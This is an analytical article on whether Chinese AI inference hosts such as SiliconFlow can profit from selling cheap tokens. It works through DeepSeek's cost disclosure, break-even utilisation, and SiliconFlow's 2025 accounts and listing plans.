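SiliconFlow reports that customers using more than a trillion tokens a month first appeared in 2026 and already account for over half of its throughput. The platform processed about 17 trillion tokens in April, so it had at most 17 such customers that month. One AI coding company was using on the order of 100 billion tokens a day before it moved from shared access to reserved chips. SiliconFlow says the move cut that customer's costs by more than half, helped by a cache that supplied over 90% of its input.

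The June funding announcement put throughput at several trillion tokens a day. Use may have kept rising after April, but it would have had to more than triple in two months to average even two trillion. The announcement also claimed overseas revenue of several million dollars a month, while the filing says only that monthly overseas revenue passed $1 million in May. The filing is the better source for both figures because it defines its measures and the company's directors are legally responsible for its contents.

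## Can a company make money selling cheap tokens?

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures suggesting that serving its own models could be extremely profitable. Over 24 hours at the end of February, its V3 and R1 services had occupied an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day's cost was:

226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

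DeepSeek then worked out what the day's tokens would have earned if it had charged R1's price for all of them.

| Tokens | Quantity | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |

These rounded quantities add up to $562,100, and DeepSeek's exact figure was $562,027. Revenue minus rent is $474,955, or 545% of the rent. Gross margin is usually stated as a share of revenue, which makes it 84.5%.

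DeepSeek acknowledged that its real revenue was much lower. V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The rent also covered only the servers in use, because DeepSeek moved idle ones to research when traffic was low. An outside host may have no other work for its servers. If DeepSeek had paid all day for the 278 servers it needed at its peak, the rent would have been $106,752 and the profit would still have been 426% of cost.

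The same day, Luchen, a smaller AI infrastructure company, announced it would close its DeepSeek service in a week. It had launched the service on Huawei's Ascend chips a month earlier. According to unwire.hk, Luchen's founder, You Yang, argued that DeepSeek's figures did not apply to companies like his. He said DeepSeek could fill its machines with users of its own app and website, while a host selling only API access needed five times as much extra capacity to keep its service stable.

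If You meant five spare servers for every busy one, DeepSeek's rent would have been $522,432. That would have left about 7% of the theoretical revenue, and free users and discounts would have turned that into a loss. So a company could match DeepSeek's software and still lose money because of its spare capacity.

An earlier estimate by You is less convincing. He calculated that a host producing 100 billion output tokens a day at R1's price of 16 yuan per million would earn 48 million yuan a month, but would need about 4,000 H800 servers costing 450 million yuan a month, for a monthly loss of roughly 400 million. His estimate implies that each server produces 25 million output tokens a day, while DeepSeek's servers were each producing about 740 million. At DeepSeek's rate, the host would need about 135 servers, which would cost 15 million yuan a month at the rent You used.

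Much of the thirtyfold difference probably comes from DeepSeek's use of large batches and expert parallelism. DeepSeek had published important parts of the software for this only days earlier, so a host that launched at the start of February would have had to serve R1 without them.

### Yuan's 40 machines

Yuan reportedly replied with an example of 40 machines that rent for 3 to 4 million yuan a month and earn more than 10 million if customers use them fully. If revenue rises in proportion to use and rent is the only cost, the point at which the host breaks even is easy to find:

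Break-even utilisation = monthly rent ÷ monthly revenue at full use

With costs of 3 to 4 million yuan and revenue of 10 million at full utilisation, the machines would break even at 30–40% utilisation. At 60%, revenue would be 6 million yuan and profit 2 to 3 million.

Yuan's assumptions look reasonable for early 2025. The rent comes to 75,000 to 100,000 yuan a month per machine, or about $1.80 to $2.40 per chip per hour if each machine has eight chips. The theoretical revenue DeepSeek reported, scaled to 40 servers, would be about 21 million yuan a month, and Yuan assumed roughly half that.

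You's reserve of five spare servers for each busy one means 17% utilisation. At that level, Yuan's machines would take in about 1.7 million yuan and lose 1.3 to 2.3 million. Their numbers are therefore compatible, and the two men disagree mostly about how busy an outside host can keep its chips.

A larger service would need proportionally less spare capacity if its customers' demand varied independently. With 100 times as many customers, fluctuations would be about a tenth as large relative to the average load. But customers in one country tend to work at the same hours, so growth doesn't remove the drop in demand at night.

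If competition halved the price of tokens in this example and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to 60–80%. If the price fell by 70%, even fully used machines would at best cover their rent. DeepSeek's output price fell by more than that between R1 and V3.2, from 16 yuan to 3, although V3.2 was also cheaper to run. A host therefore has to raise its throughput about as fast as prices fall to keep its break-even point from rising.

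Keeping chips busy brings in revenue only if users are paying. SiliconFlow's free models and sign-up credits raised its chip utilisation but brought in no revenue.

### SiliconFlow's accounts for 2025

In its listing application, filed on 30 June 2026, SiliconFlow reports separate figures for on-premise software and public cloud services, its term for shared access and reserved capacity. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

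| | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud, 2024 | 1.1 | 4.0 | −2.9 | −271.6% |
| On-premise, 2024 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 92.4% |
| Whole company, 2024 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 39.4% |
| Public cloud, 2025 | 29.3 | 64.1 | −34.8 | −119.0% |
| On-premise, 2025 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 82.5% |
| Whole company, 2025 | 55.3 | 68.6 | −13.3 | −24.0% |

The public cloud margin improved a great deal in 2025, but the company's overall margin fell by 63 percentage points because the loss-making business grew much faster than the profitable one. The loss-making business's share of revenue rose from 14.6% to 52.9%. If both businesses had kept their 2024 shares of revenue, the overall margin would have been about 53% at 2025 margins.

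The on-premise margin is high because the customer supplies the chips. It slipped in 2025, which the company attributes to new customers having more varied systems and needing more help with installation. SiliconFlow was making good money from software that ran on customers' hardware, but losing money where it paid to rent the hardware itself.

For public cloud services alone, SiliconFlow's direct cost was 2.19 yuan per yuan of revenue. According to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026), the negative margin meant that computing and other costs came to 1.24 yuan for every yuan of tokens sold. But that ratio covers the whole company, and nearly half of its revenue came from on-premise software.

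SiliconFlow loses more in total as it sells more tokens, as 中新经纬's *“AI卖水人”拟上市* (2026) describes. Its gross loss on public cloud services grew from 2.9 million yuan to 34.8 million, but its loss per yuan of sales fell from 2.72 yuan to 1.19.

Even the 2.19 yuan figure leaves out most of the free tokens. SiliconFlow records the computing as a marketing expense when someone who has never paid uses a voucher, and as a direct cost when an existing paying customer uses one. In 2025 it recorded 54.2 million yuan of computing as marketing expenses, almost as much as the 59.6 million in direct costs.

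With that computing added back, public cloud services cost 4.04 yuan per yuan of revenue in 2025, compared with 4.59 in 2024, so the margin improved only from −359% to −304%. Much of the apparent improvement in 2025 comes from how the accountants classified the vouchers. There is a case for leaving them out, since they are partly an investment in finding customers, but the computing they covered still ran on rented chips like everything else.

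The gross loss was also a small part of the company's total loss of 345.5 million yuan. Research and development cost 209.2 million, including 45.2 million for more computing. The total loss also includes 135.3 million yuan of share-based pay for staff and 23.1 million of interest on investors' redemption rights, neither of which used cash during the year. Without those two items, the loss was 187.1 million yuan.

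### Idle chips or low prices?

SiliconFlow attributes the negative margin mainly to renting computing capacity while use of that capacity was "gradually ramping up". The company had to secure enough chips to keep the service available as its user base grew quickly, and paid revenue lagged behind. 经济参考报 also cites rent, along with free vouchers. China's price war is another likely cause, since SiliconFlow matched DeepSeek's prices for much of early 2025.

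SiliconFlow's public cloud revenue was 49% of the computing rent in its direct costs. If a host breaks even at 30–40% utilisation, that revenue corresponds to utilisation of about 15–20%, which is close to You's figure and well below the level required in Yuan's example. The comparison is rough because SiliconFlow sold many models that were cheaper than R1, and some of the rent covered vouchers for paying customers.

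SiliconFlow spent 113.8 million yuan on computing to serve 36.7 trillion tokens in 2025, including free ones. That is about 3.10 yuan per million tokens, while its public cloud revenue was about 0.80 yuan per million. DeepSeek's disclosure implies a rent of only 0.81 yuan per million tokens, counting input and output together.

At DeepSeek's cost, SiliconFlow's 2025 revenue would therefore have roughly covered its rent, even with all the tokens it gave away. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's figures cover a single day, when more than half the input was already in the cache, and SiliconFlow ran many different models, some of them for images and video. But many of those models were much smaller than V3, which should have made SiliconFlow's tokens cheaper to produce. The nearly fourfold gap in cost suggests that idle chips and less efficient serving hurt SiliconFlow's finances more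 than low prices did.

Prices still mattered, because a price cut reduces revenue immediately while the rent stays the same. SiliconFlow says public cloud margins improved in 2025 because of larger scale, a faster engine and better utilisation, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. The 2024 figures are also a poor baseline, because public cloud revenue was only 1.1 million yuan that year and almost any growth would have reduced the fixed rent as a share of revenue.

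### The plan to reach profit

The company expects to keep losing money in the near term. It plans to pay less for chips, get more tokens from each one, keep them busier and sell more reserved capacity.

SiliconFlow plans to sign annual leases, which would commit it to paying rent whether or not customers come. Its revenue-sharing agreements with computing centres remove that risk but give up some of the profit when demand is high. If the owner of Yuan's 40 machines took 40% of revenue instead of a fixed rent, SiliconFlow would have money left over even at 10% utilisation. At full use it would keep 6 million yuan a month, compared with 6 to 7 million under a fixed rent. Given SiliconFlow's record on utilisation, revenue sharing looks like a good deal, provided that computing centres will accept it while chips are scarce.

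Reserved capacity passes some of the same risk to customers, because those who pay a fixed fee for a group of chips also pay for the hours the chips sit idle. This business grew from 7 customers to 49 in 2025 and brought in 15.0 million yuan, slightly more than shared access. But some of its customers pay by the token, so SiliconFlow still bears the cost when their chips are idle. The company also hopes that customers in other countries and with different kinds of work will use its chips when Chinese demand is low.

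Finally, SiliconFlow plans to rely less on vouchers. If its public cloud services had broken even in 2025 and it had given non-paying users nothing, its adjusted loss of 187.1 million yuan would still have been about 98 million. To cover that loss at a 30% margin, it would have needed around 330 million yuan of public cloud revenue, eleven times what it had. This assumes that research and staff costs stay the same, but SiliconFlow expects research spending to rise.

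Growth of that size is possible. Daily token use more than tripled between December 2025 and April 2026, and the balance sheet suggests that sales rose too. Customers owed SiliconFlow 51.0 million yuan at the end of April, up from 10.6 million at the end of December, even though they had paid about three-quarters of the December balance. The company must therefore have billed at least 48 million yuan in those four months, including tax, close to its revenue for all of 2025. The unpaid bills don't show whether those sales were profitable, and SiliconFlow has to pay for chips while it waits for customers to pay.

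SiliconFlow applied to list under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules, which lets specialist technology companies list before they are profitable. It counts as "pre-commercial" because its annual revenue is below the HK$250 million that the chapter requires of a commercial company. It expects to pass that threshold by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly quadrupling its 2025 revenue.

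经济参考报 calculated that the cash and deposits SiliconFlow held at the end of 2025 would last about 18 months at that year's rate of spending, 14.8 million yuan a month. The funding rounds of April and June 2026 raised 1.26 billion yuan, enough for another seven years at the same rate, though spending will surely increase.

The same investors could eventually sell their shares back to SiliconFlow. PwC's *Accountant's Report on Historical Financial Information*, part of the listing application, records 498.6 million yuan of redemption liabilities for these rights at the end of 2025. The company's directors think the only likely trigger is a failure to list before 31 December 2030. If SiliconFlow lists, the liabilities become equity.

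The listing was still some way off in late 2026. China's securities regulator received SiliconFlow's filing for an overseas listing on 19 October and showed its status as "received" on 30 October, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收”* (2026). That status means the regulator has begun to process the filing but is still far from approving it. The Hong Kong application lapses after six months unless the company renews it, and a renewal would normally include newer accounts. By early December, SiliconFlow did not appear to have published results for the first half of 2026.

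### Can larger companies squeeze out the middleman?

A host like SiliconFlow is an intermediary between chipmakers, data-centre owners and model developers, any of which could sell tokens directly. Hu sees this as the main risk in the business. It is serious because each rival has an advantage that better serving software may not overcome.

Cloud companies can own their chips. An H800 server bought for about 2 million yuan and used for four years costs some 42,000 yuan a month, before electricity and other running costs, while the host in Yuan's example pays 75,000 to 100,000 in rent. The owner could therefore break even at perhaps half the utilisation that the renter needs. It can also move idle chips to other work, as DeepSeek does, or accept losses on tokens to win customers for its other services.

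Model developers can design a model and its serving software together, and they set the price that every other host has to compete with. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4-Pro was a quarter of SiliconFlow's. A developer could also stop publishing its best models. SiliconFlow warns investors that it depends heavily on the supply of good open-source models, according to KrASIA's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute*. It also depends on the companies that lease it compute, since five suppliers accounted for 70.8% of its purchases in 2025.

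SiliconFlow argues that it can make money by being neutral. It says large companies tend to tie customers to their own chips and models, while it doesn't, and that it doesn't compete with the businesses that build applications on the models it hosts. The argument has some merit, because chip makers without a large cloud business need someone to make popular models run well on their hardware, and regional computing centres need someone to bring them users.

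But large clouds also sell other companies' models when customers want them. Tencent, for example, cut its price for another developer's model in June 2026. Neutrality matters most to customers who use several makes of chip or don't want to depend on Alibaba or Tencent, and it's unclear how much extra they will pay for it. Frost & Sullivan ranked SiliconFlow as the largest independent supplier of tokens in China in 2025 and the fourth largest overall, with 1.5% of the market.
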